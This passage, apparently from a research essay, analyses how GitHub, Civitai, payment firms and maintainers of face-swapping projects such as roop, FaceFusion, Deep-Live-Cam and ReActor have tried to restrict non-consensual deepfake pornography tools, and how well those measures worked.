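The leaders also complained of unfair treatment, since the rival project that linked to a pornographic website had apparently not faced the same restrictions or had to do the same work. Widder and colleagues were not sure that the project they studied had broken GitHub's content rules, and they urged hosts to publish clear policies and enforce them consistently. Pressure from hosts clearly influenced these maintainers, but other maintainers have less reason to follow their example if hosts pressure one project and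 not a worse one.

### The crash logs

Open-source code makes it easier to find harms built into software. A participant recalled that someone had hidden a cryptocurrency miner in a closed-source face-swapping app, where users could not inspect the code. In an open project, other developers could find the miner and see who had added it. Widder and colleagues contrast such harms, which come from how people build software, with harms that come from how people use it. The code of a face-swapping program does not show whose faces people are swapping.

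One leader did sometimes learn from crash logs, the technical records he could receive when the program failed, that users had been making pornography. "I try not to read what those are", he told Widder. He accepted that one could argue for banning these users as soon as he saw the logs, but he overlooked what he learned from them because they helped him improve the software.

He may also have held back because a log probably would not show whether the person in the video had consented, and because users might stop sending logs if bans followed. But the forum's ban made no exception for consent, because moderators could not check it. The leader had evidence and could have imposed a ban, but he put the quality of the software first. Someone who read only the strict forum rules would have overestimated how far this community was willing to go to enforce them.

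### roop's founder walks away

The founder of roop released it on GitHub on 28 May 2023. It could put a new face into a video using a single photograph, with no training. The dated README history of roop (2023) shows that within four days the founder had added a disclaimer calling it "just a hobby project" for learning about AI. Users had to get consent from the people whose faces they used and could not hide that a video was a deepfake. The founder had also built in a check meant to stop the program from working on inappropriate media.

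The leaders in Widder's study had rejected this kind of filter. The founder may have been anticipating criticism, but there is no sign in the README history that a host had asked for the filter. By 1 June there were already too many requests for installation help to handle, and the README had a warning that they would be "closed without ceremony".

According to the closing notice in roop's README, a developer with permission to change the code published a "problematic video" in the project's documentation while the founder was taking a break in July and August. It stayed there for two weeks, until somebody contacted the founder. The founder called this "a complete breach of trust" and had neither the interest nor the time to oversee software "with such ethical issues". The notice does not describe the video, name the developer, or connect the incident with any later project.

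The built-in check could not prevent this breach because it restricted what users could make, not what a trusted collaborator could publish. The project had thousands of followers but seems to have depended on one person for oversight. Day's group had observed that larger projects tend to have better oversight and that small ones need to think harder about risk. A second maintainer who had to approve every change might well have caught the video before it appeared.

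### What the forks kept

Other developers had started building on roop before its founder left, and they made different choices about its rules. The table gives each project's GitHub stars, which work like public bookmarks. The comparison is rough because Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, recorded the counts on different dates.

| Project | Started | Rules | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|
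| roop | 28 May 2023 | Built-in check; users must get consent and label deepfakes | 29,760 (May 2025) |
| A fork advertised as "uncensored" | 8 June 2023 | A disclaimer suggests getting consent and labelling deepfakes | 2,416 (December 2024) |
| FaceFusion | 17 August 2023 | The program stops when it detects sexual content | 22,756 (May 2025) |
| Deep-Live-Cam | 24 September 2023 | Built-in check; users must get consent and label deepfakes | 39,728 (November 2024) |

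The "uncensored" fork supports part of the prediction in Widder's study. Its developer copied roop about a week after the check appeared, well before the founder resigned, and was still updating the fork in January 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms. Roop's founder had written that users "must" get consent, but in the fork's disclaimer this is only a suggestion. However, not all users switched to the fork. It had about 8% as many stars as roop, and the two most popular successors both had filters. Stars are an imperfect measure, since someone planning to abuse a tool may prefer not to bookmark it in public, and they don't measure how well the filters work. Still, having a filter did not prevent a face-swapping project from becoming popular.

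An early copy of roop's README on GitHub credits FaceFusion's creator as a contributor, though GitHub does not list FaceFusion as a fork. In FaceFusion's *FAQ*, the developers explain why the program may halt after analysing a file: "We don't allow NSFW content due to ethical considerations." They also chose an OpenRAIL licence, a type that forbids listed uses. Many participants in Widder's study had considered filters and restrictive terms like these pointless or impossible for their own project.

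A filter can also spread when people copy the code. A Hugging Face discussion titled *Legal issue(s)* concerned an unofficial online version of FaceFusion whose users had reported seeing other people's sexual images. The person running it blamed a fault in the site's memory and said the app simply installed FaceFusion with its filter unchanged. Removing a filter takes at least some effort, and many people who copy a program have no reason to make that effort.

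Deep-Live-Cam can put a new face on someone during a live video call. Its README names roop's founder as the base author, and its disclaimer resembles roop's in content and wording. The developers write that their check blocks nudity, graphic content and sensitive material such as war footage, and that they may add watermarks or shut the project down "if legally required". An earlier webcam project by the same developer was a fork of a copy of roop whose name advertised sexual content, according to the project's *Pull requests* page on GitHub. Restrictions that one developer drops can evidently return in a later version.

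A nudity filter does not stop impersonation, though, and Deep-Live-Cam's rules on impersonation are less convincing. Users are supposed to label deepfakes when they share them online, but the README listed surprising people on Omegle, a video-call site for strangers, among the program's uses. That would be hard to do if the face carried a label. Deep-Live-Cam's developers, like FaceFusion's, also offered a ready-made version for non-technical users, which removes much of the difficulty that some of Widder's participants had relied on.

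In August 2024 Deep-Live-Cam briefly topped GitHub's list of trending projects, as Biometric Update's *Free face swap tool goes to number one on GitHub* reported. The open-source project catalogue Ecosyste.ms counted 5,810 forks that November, and another catalogue, legost.in, counted 13,670 in June 2026. Many of these are probably untouched copies, and nobody has established how many developers removed the check.

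Roop and its successors relied on face-swapping models from a project called InsightFace. According to FaceFusion's developers, InsightFace decided for ethical reasons not to release higher-resolution versions. This was a stronger form of restraint because nobody could fork models that had never been published. But as with GPT-2, withholding the models had an effect only until other people built substitutes. FaceFusion found another way to improve its results, and in December 2024 the "uncensored" fork added an alternative model with a higher-resolution option.

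### What a resignation can do

By resigning, the founder of roop could withdraw personal approval of the project and future work on the official version. The loss of work matters more over time, because an unmaintained program tends to stop working as the software around it changes, though this can be slow. The founder left the code online, and the closing notice assured users that they could still use roop.

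Deleting it would have removed the best-known copy but not the 6,742 forks on GitHub that Ecosyste.ms recorded in May 2025. The leaders in Widder's study were therefore right that closing one project does not end the technology. But FaceFusion and Deep-Live-Cam needed developers willing to spend years on them, so their success does not show that volunteers' decisions make no difference.

A maintainer who leaves gives up the power to set rules. Roop's founder could have removed the developer's access, deleted the video and gone on deciding what the official version would permit, or at least chosen a successor to make those decisions. The founder had no obligation to do either, and it would be unfair to expect a volunteer to supervise a hobby project indefinitely. But if the maintainers who worry most about misuse are also the most likely to quit, the remaining projects will tend to be run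 by people who worry less. FaceFusion and Deep-Live-Cam kept filters because their developers chose to.

Resigning can also be a public statement if other developers learn the reason. They would have learned from the fuller notice about the risk of giving collaborators too much access and the burden of supervising such a tool. By May 2025, Ecosyste.ms's copy of the notice from GitHub mentioned only a lack of interest and time.

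## GitHub's removal of undressing apps

FaceFusion and Deep-Live-Cam have filters because their developers wanted them. When developers don't want any limits, the host can still disable the project. In July 2019, GitHub disabled copies of DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. GitHub had no rule about such tools at the time, so it relied on one about pornography. It wrote a specific rule in 2024 and has since changed what that rule covers.

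### DeepNude

In June 2019 Samantha Cole, a reporter at the technology site Motherboard, heard that an anonymous programmer was planning to sell an app called DeepNude, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *After DeepNude, ideas for more conscientious coverage of synthetic media* (2019). The app turned a photograph of a woman into a realistic nude within seconds. The programmer, who went by "Alberto", had trained it on thousands of pictures of naked women, and it worked only on women. Alberto said this was because such pictures are easy to find online, according to Information Professionals Association's *Creator of DeepNude, App That Undresses Photos of Women, Takes It Offline*. *Seeing Through Poor Uses of AI* reports that the app had been downloaded more than 500,000 times since its release in March.

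Motherboard published Cole's story on Wednesday 26 June. The app's server crashed, and by Thursday afternoon Alberto had withdrawn DeepNude for good. Thalen (2019), in *GitHub bans copies of ‘DeepNude’ app that undresses women in photos*, quotes the explanation that "the probability that people will misuse it is too high". This explanation is odd because the app's only function was to undress women in photographs. Alberto had offered it for about three months and withdrew it within a day of the story, so publicity probably mattered more than any new concern about misuse.

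As Alberto had also predicted, copies circulated. By 2 July people were sharing cracked versions, and some developers were taking the program apart to improve it or release it as open source (The Register, *DeepNude's makers tried to deep-six their pervy AI app*, 2019). Several of these versions appeared on GitHub. GitHub disabled them in early July and told Motherboard that it did not "proactively monitor" what users posted but did investigate reports of abuse.

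GitHub's guidelines told users not to post pornography or "obscene sexual content", though they allowed code related to sexuality. Slashdot's *GitHub Removed Open Source Versions of 'Deepfakes' Porn App DeepNude* (2019) reproduces the passage, which does not mention the consent of the person depicted. The rule was aimed at people who post obscene material, but a program that makes nudes may contain no images. GitHub could stretch the rule to cover DeepNude because hardly anyone would defend the app. The rule would have been little help in deciding whether to remove a face-swapping program that some people used for satire and others for pornography.

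Because GitHub acted only on reports, a copy stayed up until somebody complained. Open-source copies were back on GitHub by mid-July, according to Alptraum (2019) in *The Scariest Thing About DeepNude Wasn't the Software*.

### Pressure before the 2024 rule

The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an American campaign group, put GitHub on its annual "Dirty Dozen List" of companies in 2023 and again in 2024. It explained the second listing in a letter of 3 April to the heads of GitHub and Microsoft, *GitHub on 2024 Dirty Dozen List* (2024). Its researchers counted 54 "nudification" projects on GitHub in May 2023 and 68 in February 2024. NCOSE calls this a 20% increase, but it is closer to 26%. DeepNude's original source code was still on the site almost five years after GitHub had said it was removing such projects.

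NCOSE had also submitted numerous reports through GitHub's official form in November 2023 and followed up each one in December. By April it had received only an automatic reply saying that GitHub was investigating. A host that relies on reports has to act on them. A woman who found her own face in a fake nude would probably have given up sooner than NCOSE, which had staff to pursue its complaints. This is one organisation's experience, though, and NCOSE was not a neutral party.

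The letter asked GitHub to ban software for sexual deepfakes, "nudifying" and AI-generated pornography in general, including in private projects. It also asked GitHub to ban programs that collect pornographic pictures in bulk, to look for violations itself instead of waiting for reports, and to protect school pupils with private settings and parental controls. The first ban would have covered tools that make pornography of consenting adults or of people who do not exist.

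GitHub published a draft rule on 18 April, eight days after NCOSE made its list public. In *VICTORY! Microsoft’s GitHub Takes Concrete Steps to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse*, NCOSE calls this timing "highly unlikely to be a coincidence". Its two years of campaigning may have had some influence, but a large company seldom drafts a policy and clears it with its lawyers in eight days, and NCOSE admits that GitHub never acknowledged the campaign. NCOSE did not notice the new rule until September, when the White House cited it while announcing voluntary commitments by technology companies. NCOSE says GitHub made the change "quietly", although GitHub had announced it on its blog and invited comments for a month.

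GitHub gave its reasons in *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI*. People were worried about faked videos and calls in 2024, a major election year, and several well-known cases of NCII had led to a wave of state and federal bills. GitHub was therefore responding at least partly to outside pressure, though no law yet required the rule. The press and lawmakers probably deserve more credit than any single campaign.

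### What developers objected to

The draft banned tools built to make fake NCII or disinformation, along with any project that might "encourage, promote, support, or suggest in any way" that people make such content. GitHub modeled it on its 2021 rules for exploit code, which permit security research but not projects used in active attacks. The comparison is imperfect because a network attack leaves traces, and its victims can often tell which program the attacker used. GitHub can't observe someone making a fake nude on a home computer, so it has to judge a project mainly by its design and how its developers present it.

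Developers replied in GitHub's public thread *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools*. The first commenter asked whether the rule would ban Stable Diffusion and the many programs that work with it. People often train small add-ons that make Stable Diffusion depict a particular person, and anyone can use these to make intimate images. A GitHub employee answered that general-purpose tools would be allowed and that the company was concerned only with projects made specifically for NCII or disinformation, or that encouraged them. The commenter had already seen that if the rule exempted one of the most common tools for making deepfakes, it might not prevent many of them.

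GitHub could have avoided this objection only by banning Stable Diffusion, which would have punished many people who had done nothing wrong. Its employee claimed only that the rule would "significantly limit the availability of tools configured for harm to a mass audience". DeepNude was such a tool because users needed no skill and did not have to choose a model or write a prompt. A ban on ready-made tools could still protect some people from classmates or colleagues who would not bother to learn anything harder.

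Others complained that the rule was vague. One asked how often people would have to misuse a tool before GitHub banned it, and what would happen if its developer advertised it as something else, the way shops sell sex toys as massage wands. This commenter wanted rules, preferably made by governments, about the finished images instead. Another compared deepfake tools to kitchen knives. A third did not mind a ban on pornography but did not trust GitHub to identify misinformation, since "everyone IS a liar".

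The complaint about disguise was the strongest of these, and GitHub did not really answer it. Its staff said they would consider a project's context and how its developers described its use. That approach works best against people who are open about what they are doing. Rules about finished images would not solve the problem either, because GitHub hosts the programs, and the images appear on other sites after the harm has begun.

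One developer asked about models with their safety training removed, which researchers use to study bias and writers use for fiction. GitHub said it would generally allow these, but acknowledged that there would be grey areas and said users could appeal. Another developer had once reported programs for cheating in online games and been told that GitHub would do nothing, and asked why it was now acting only against AI tools. GitHub replied that it had received the feedback and was making no further changes, though it could easily have argued that fake nudes do more harm than cheating in games.

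Tucker and colleagues confirm that the rule took effect on 21 May 2024 with its wording unchanged. Developers therefore had less influence over it than over the exploit-code rules. They did get a public assurance that general-purpose tools were safe from the rule, which they could quote if GitHub later threatened one. But the assurance was in a comment and a blog post, and the rule still contained the words "suggest in any way".

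### DeepFaceLab and the links to a forum

DeepFaceLab was one of the most popular face-swapping programs on GitHub, with 17,200 stars by April 2025, according to *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025). Shortly before the rule took effect, DeepFaceLab's author, who uses the name iperov, wrote in the thread that GitHub would remove the project in three days. GitHub's support staff had asked iperov to remove links to MrDeepFakes, then the best-known website for non-consensual deepfake pornography. Iperov objected that the links led only to the site's forum.

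People learned to use DeepFaceLab on the MrDeepFakes forum. NCOSE claims in its letter that the program's guide was available only there and, citing web traffic data, that GitHub was among the ten sites that sent the forum the most visitors. A beginner who wanted to put an actor's face into a comedy sketch therefore had to look for instructions on a site full of sexual videos of women made without their consent. Some years earlier, the maintainers in Widder's study had complained that GitHub tolerated a rival project with similar links.

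Iperov made two arguments against the rule. The first was that it could apply even to Photoshop, and that GitHub might remove the links one day and the whole project the next year. This was a fair criticism of the wording, though nobody at GitHub had proposed applying it to Photoshop. The second was that removing such projects would drive researchers underground, leaving nobody with examples for training deepfake detectors. Iperov had spent several years on an improvement to face replacement and had planned to publish it, but because of the rule it would now go only to "VIP customers".

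Detectors need examples, and they are useful against a forged speech by a politician. They do much less for victims of NCII because, as Ding and Suresh point out, the people who make these images often label them as fake. GitHub's request also did not prevent any research, since iperov could have deleted the links and published the new work. If iperov carried out the threat, the public lost a research tool, but would-be abusers who were not VIP customers also lost a better program.

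GitHub's staff replied politely that they did not want to remove research from public view. They hoped iperov would keep the project open with "a few modifications" and offered more time. Tucker and colleagues report that GitHub took down some projects because it considered them specifically aimed at NCII or disinformation, but gave other users a chance to make changes. DeepFaceLab was evidently in the second group.

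NCOSE later announced that GitHub had removed DeepFaceLab. If so, the removal did not last. Ding and Suresh found the project on GitHub in April 2025. In May, Ars Technica (2025) reported that it had been read-only since November but that anyone could still copy the code. Like roop, it no longer gets improvements on GitHub.

### ReActor and its nudity detector

ReActor is a face-swapping extension for popular Stable Diffusion programs and credits the developers of roop. GitHub blocked it, and its developer released a new version. The new README, copied in ComfyDeploy's *How comfyui-reactor-node works in ComfyUI*, describes the project as "based on blocked ReActor" and "SFW-Friendly" (safe for work). According to the list of changes, the developer added a nudity detector "to not violate GitHub rules".

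ReActor's developer was unusually frank about adding its check to get back onto GitHub, whereas roop's founder had apparently added a similar one unprompted. ReActor's README has a disclaimer, closely resembling roop's, that promises preventive measures against unethical uses but only suggests that users get consent from the people whose faces they use.

The detector is also stricter than GitHub's rule, which concerns sexual images of people who have not consented. It is meant to stop the program from processing any adult content, including an actor's own scenes. Like the moderators in Widder's study, the program cannot check consent, so it has to refuse all such content.

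The filter survived at least some opposition from users. Ecosyste.ms' *gourieff/comfyui-reactor issues and pull requests* lists a 2025 proposal to remove the detector, which was closed, and another to let users adjust its sensitivity, which was still open three months later. A maintainer who adds a filter only to satisfy a host might be expected to weaken it when users complain, but having already lost the project once probably made this developer less willing to do so.

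GitHub's threat worked on ReActor because its developer wanted to stay. Users of image generators go to GitHub to look for extensions, report faults and find updates, and a project that leaves has to rebuild all that elsewhere. Iperov also talked of finding a new platform, yet DeepFaceLab was still on GitHub a year later. The threat doesn't work against someone who only wants to put a file online and is willing to do so under a new name.

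### The current test

A copy of the rule from May 2026 keeps the broad opening of the 2024 version. It adds that GitHub judges a project "in context" and lists the factors it may consider. The right-hand column below gives an example of each factor from projects that GitHub or their own maintainers have dealt with.

| What GitHub may consider | Example |
|---|---|
| How the developer has configured the project | ReActor's nudity detector |
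| How the developer markets it | DeepNude's promise to undress a woman "with a single click" |
| Its README and other documentation | ReActor's description of itself as "SFW-Friendly" |
| The external sites it links to | DeepFaceLab's links to the MrDeepFakes forum |
| The support its maintainers give | The refusal of Widder's maintainers to help with pornography |
| Anything else that suggests it will further a banned use | None specified |

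Only the first factor concerns what the program does. The next four are mostly about what its developers say, whom they help and where they send people. A developer can therefore satisfy much of the test by editing a page of text, without changing how the program works. The commenter who brought up massage wands had noticed this weakness.

Text and links still affect who uses a program. Most people who want a fake nude can't judge a program from its code, so they depend on a description of what it does and a guide to using it. If GitHub removes both, an experienced programmer loses nothing, but a beginner may never find the tool. The test also gives maintainers credit for refusing to help abusers, which GitHub's earlier treatment of Widder's project had not obviously done.

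GitHub has also changed the list of banned purposes. The 2024 draft listed NCII and disinformation. The current rule lists sexual material involving minors, violent extremist propaganda and NCII, but not disinformation. A project made for political forgeries therefore no longer breaks this rule for that reason alone, though GitHub may still deal with some disinformation tools under its other policies.

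People who worried about GitHub deciding what counts as misinformation have therefore got much of what they wanted, at least in this rule, although GitHub refused to change the text when they asked. The purposes that remain in the rule are easier to define. Moderators can disagree at length about whether a satirical video of a president is disinformation, but they are unlikely to disagree about a program that advertises fake nudes of classmates.

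### Whether there are fewer such tools

Nobody has published a count that compares GitHub before and after its May 2024 rule. NCOSE's figures of 54 and 68 projects both predate the rule. Ding and Suresh searched GitHub for "deepfake" in about April 2025 and got 7,200 results, but such a search also returns detectors, coursework and abandoned copies. They cite NCOSE's 2023 letter for their claim that most of the projects generate sexual content, so that claim predates the rule and comes from the campaign against GitHub. A useful count would repeat NCOSE's search with the same terms and check what each project does.

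WIRED reported in January 2025 that more than a dozen programs used by makers of non-consensual pornography had escaped detection on GitHub. The rule had been in effect for eight months, long enough for GitHub to have found the better-known ones. The report is good evidence that enforcement had gaps, but little evidence of how large they were, because the number of projects GitHub had removed by then is unknown.

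Removing code also has a limited effect on people who never visit GitHub. Ding and Suresh describe about 200 "nudifying" programs and services that build on open-source models and let someone with no technical skill make an image in minutes. Their operators already have the code, so the services would keep working even if GitHub deleted every undressing project. According to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025), the main address of one frequently cited service drew 1.98 million visits in October 2025.

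### What happened when MrDeepFakes closed

The site that DeepFaceLab had linked to disappeared in May 2025, along with its videos and forum. According to its closing notice, quoted in NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025), "a critical service provider" had permanently ended its service, and the site had lost data and would not return. In *Mr. Deepfakes, the biggest deepfake porn site on the internet*, 404 Media could not establish which provider had withdrawn or why, and many members soon found one another again on the messaging service Telegram.

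MrDeepFakes had started a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) investigated whether the activity moved again. They collected weekly post counts from three other sites between November 2024 and September 2025. One was 4chan, where they studied a request board. They did not name the other two, to avoid sending them visitors.

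Deepfake posts could have risen after May just because the sites were growing, so Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro built a synthetic control. For each site, they took the sections for other kinds of pornography and found the weighted mix whose activity had most closely matched that of the deepfake section until late April. They assumed that this mix would continue to show how the deepfake section would have developed if nothing had happened. The estimated effect is the difference between the deepfake section's actual activity and that of the mix.

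They then repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, as if it were the affected one. If the deepfake section departs from its mixture more than any other section does, chance is a less likely explanation. On Website A, the deepfake section had the largest departure of the 27, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time.

| Site and section | What they counted | Average weekly difference | Rank among sections | Probability by chance |
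|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1 of 27 | 4% |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 | 4% |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1 of 51 | 2% |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 | 2% |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23 of 43 | 54% |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8 of 48 | 17% |

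Activity rose clearly in the deepfake section of Website A and the "AI-generated" section of Website B. The 4chan result is weaker than its size suggests, because the method had only ten sections to compare and so could not give a probability below 10%. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also read a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board and found that 86% asked for fake sexual images of someone. Most targets seemed to be private individuals, often described as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates.

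Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the activity moved between sites and did not decline. It is hard to say how much the closure of MrDeepFakes contributed to this, because several other things happened that spring. On 28 April, a week before the site closed, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish NCII, including AI-generated images, and requires platforms to remove it on request. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treat the Act's passage and the closure as a single event and say they cannot separate them.

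The timing on Website A fits neither explanation well. Its deepfake section began to rise above the mixture in mid-March, about seven weeks before MrDeepFakes closed and around a British deadline for websites to assess their risk of hosting illegal content. Users may have moved early because they expected the new laws, as Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest, but something unrelated may have started the rise. The timing on 4chan is a problem for a different reason. The site was offline from 14 to 25 April, so the period after the House vote began just as its users were returning.

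Better image generators could have produced much the same result. If AI tools improved during 2025, AI-generated pornography would have grown faster than other kinds even if MrDeepFakes had stayed open, and comparing it with a mixture of other kinds would not have accounted for this. On Website B, only posts labelled "AI-generated" increased, while those labelled "Fakes" hardly changed and those labelled "Celebrities" fell slightly. The "AI-generated" label was also fairly new and can cover pictures of people who do not exist, and users may have changed how they labelled their posts.

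The size of the increase is another reason to doubt that former members of MrDeepFakes account for most of it. An earlier count by Han and colleagues, which the study cites, found 48,734 posts there, or about 134 a week over the site's seven years. Website A alone gained more than five times as many posts a week. Posts on the two sites are not quite the same thing, and MrDeepFakes was presumably busier towards the end, but its members would still have had to suddenly post far more to account for the increase. Growth in the number of people making these images seems a better explanation for most of the rise than displacement.

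This evidence does not directly test GitHub's rule, because the closure removed a place to share images and learn how to make them, but people kept their programs. It does suggest that demand was growing faster than the loss of one large site could reduce it. The tools had also changed since DeepNude. Indicator dates the change to 2023, when general-purpose AI models made it possible to target any woman using a single photograph and no technical skill. GitHub's rule deliberately exempts general-purpose tools, and many of the models they run are hosted elsewhere. Seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in response to a plain request, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026).

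## Civitai's ban on models of real people, and their move to Hugging Face

GitHub's rule exempts general-purpose image generators, but these become much better at depicting a particular woman once someone has made a model of her. Hobbyists shared such models mostly on Civitai, which until May 2025 forbade only sexual pictures of the people they depicted. The site banned the models themselves after a payment firm stopped serving it, and some users then copied thousands of them to Hugging Face.

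### How a likeness model works

Civitai opened in November 2022 and is backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its users share versions of image generators such as Stable Diffusion, adapted to produce a certain style, composition or person. A likeness model is a small add-on that makes a generator depict a particular real person.

Most likeness models use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Each layer of an image generator multiplies its input by a large grid of numbers, W, which the developer set during training. Someone who makes a LoRA leaves W unchanged and trains two much smaller grids, B and A, whose product the generator adds to W. If W is 1,000 by 1,000, it holds a million numbers, while a B of 1,000 by 8 and an A of 8 by 1,000 hold only 16,000 together. This makes a LoRA quick to train and easy to share.

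*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that many makers of likeness models had used as few as 20 photographs of a person. According to one video tutorial, a well-equipped home computer can produce a model in 15 minutes. Likeness models have harmless uses, such as fan art of a film character or satire of a politician, but the same files can also be used to make pornography.

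### A rule that ended at the download

Civitai's old policy prohibited portraying real people "in any mature or suggestive context". In practice, this applied to what visitors could see on the site, such as the sample pictures advertising a model. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a likeness model with non-suggestive sample pictures did not strictly break the rule, whatever people later made with it. Some makers hardly hid their intentions. One wrote that the training pictures had biased a model towards sexual output, and Civitai was still hosting it.

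Civitai also hosted models for depicting particular sexual acts. In 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, Emanuel Maiberg, who had covered the site since 2023, describes how people in online groups devoted to nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) used these together with the models of real people. They downloaded one of each, combined them on their own computers or a rented server, and posted the resulting pictures, which Civitai forbade, on Telegram, social media or pornographic sites.

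Civitai tightened restrictions on its own site's image generator after an earlier investigation. According to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, one measure blocked prompts that combined a celebrity's name with sexual terms. The block did not affect anyone who downloaded the models. Some users also resented a new content filter, and one complained that adult content had "made Civitai unique". A volunteer who wanted stricter rules would have struggled to win a vote among the site's users.

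Civitai seems to have had more success with its rule on children, which covered models as well as pictures. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to produce photorealistic minors. Civitai reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material and was removing five to ten models a month, so it could evidently screen uploads when it wanted to. The researchers relied on names and descriptions, however, so they could have missed disguised models, as could Civitai.

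### Almost 35,000 models

Hawkins and colleagues first collected the records of every model on Civitai that its maker had tagged "Celebrity", up to December 2024. They found 34,439 models, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total. Users added almost 2,400 in December alone. Makers used the tag loosely, since more than 1,000 of the models were also tagged for Instagram, and one woman depicted by a model had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

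The second part covered Civitai and Hugging Face. The researchers searched for models named after Stable Diffusion or Flux, a newer image generator, and left out those with very few downloads. They labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand, using the models' names and descriptions. About 2,080 were likeness models, and 96% of these depicted women. On Civitai, models of women accounted for 98% of likeness-model downloads.

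| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Models examined | 5,158 | 10,191 |
| Likeness models among them | 197 (4%) | 1,884 (18%) |
| Downloads of the likeness models | About 78,000 a month | About 1.5 million in total |

These figures measure supply better than harm, because one person may download hundreds of models and one model can produce any number of pictures. Hawkins and colleagues generated no pictures, for ethical reasons, so they judged each model's purpose from its description. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy" and 0.2% the tag "nude". But makers had good reason to avoid sexual tags on a site that banned sexual pictures of real people, so the share intended for pornography was probably higher. None of the descriptions the researchers examined mentioned the subject's consent.

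A small group of makers produced many of the 34,439 models. The models came from 2,804 accounts, about half of which had uploaded only one, while a single account had uploaded 975. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hosts could slow the supply by banning users as well as deleting models. The most active makers would presumably open new accounts, but they would lose their followers each time.

### Tips and bounties

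Civitai users can tip model makers in Buzz, a virtual currency they buy at about $1 per 1,000. The "Celebrity" models had received almost 1.5 million Buzz in tips, worth about $1,500. That is roughly four cents per model, so tips can't have been the main reason for making them. Recognition from other users seems a likelier motive, as in most hobbyist communities.

A user could post a bounty by describing a model they wanted and offering Buzz to whoever made the best one, according to 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People*. Many early bounties were for models of celebrities and influencers, almost all of them women. At least one was for a model of a private person with no significant public presence online. An influencer who learned of a bounty for a model of her said she did not know what she could do about it.

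Bounties let users who did not know how to train a model get one made of a person they chose, by someone who might never have heard of that person. The maintainers in Widder's study had refused to help people who wanted pornography of someone they knew. Civitai officially forbade such pictures too, but its bounties gave strangers a reason to train the model, which was the hardest part of the work. It is unclear how much this mattered, because 404 Media reported examples of bounties for real people but not the total that users spent on them.

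### Payment firms force the ban

Payment processors, the companies that handle card payments, got Civitai to remove models of real people within a month, after two years of critical reporting had not persuaded it to. In May 2025 the site banned depictions of incest, self-harm, hypnosis, guns pointed at people and several fetishes. It also stopped users from earning money with content depicting real people and made that content harder to find. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* attributes all these changes to pressure from payment processors.

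On 20 May Civitai announced that its payment provider, which it did not name, had cut it off despite the concessions, leaving the site unable to take credit cards. Two days later, Civitai said in its *Policy Update* (2025) that it would remove every model and image of a real person. The ban covered both public figures and private individuals, and it applied even to innocent pictures, such as fan art of film characters that showed the actor's face.

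Civitai gave two reasons for removing models of real people. It said the removal was "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and had to be finished that week. It also cited stricter laws, especially the European Union's AI Act and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump had signed a few days earlier. The payment firms probably mattered more. They set the deadline, and the American law concerns published intimate images, whereas Civitai also removed models and harmless portraits. Civitai may have preferred to blame the laws because users would know it could not negotiate them.

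The announcement gives little sign that Civitai had changed its mind about models of real people. It reminded users that it had "spoken at length about the value of likeness content", and said it was working with other companies on ways to verify consent, which might let some of the models return. If consent checks worked, they would be better than a total ban because people could share models of themselves. But Civitai adopted the ban to get its card payments back, so it might well relax the rule if a more tolerant firm agreed to process its payments.

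Payment firms are effective enforcers because a commercial host can't easily do without them, but they are unaccountable. GitHub published its draft rule on deepfake tools and answered developers' objections, though it changed nothing in response. Civitai's users did not know which payment firm had made the demands, and could not read them or appeal against them. The same pressure that led Civitai to remove models of real women also led it to remove drawings of hypnosis, which harm no particular person.

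### Five thousand copies on Hugging Face

Several users began saving models as soon as Civitai mentioned the payment firm's demands, before it banned likeness models. They organised on Discord and at first wanted to save everything on the site. Some may simply have disliked losing other people's work. After the 22 May announcement, they focused on models of real people. The Discord server had over 100 members by 27 May and several hundred by July.

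Civitai had promised to leave the models available to their uploaders for a short time, but many became inaccessible sooner than the archivists expected. One archivist told Maiberg that there were "many thousands such models which cannot be backed up". In a Telegram group for making non-consensual intimate imagery, users urged one another to download what they could, and a prolific member said the removals were a real problem.

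In July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that the archivists had saved more than 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich, who had been collecting data from Civitai, gave the reporter a list of models the site had deleted, and the reporter checked it against the archive. The list contained at least 50,000 likeness models, which is plausible, since 34,439 at the end of 2024 plus 2,400 a month would give about 46,000 by the end of May.

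About one in ten deleted models had reappeared on Hugging Face within two months. The true number of surviving copies must be higher, because people also had private copies and could upload them elsewhere. Even so, 5,000 is far more than the 197 likeness models that Hawkins and colleagues found on Hugging Face in their smaller sample.

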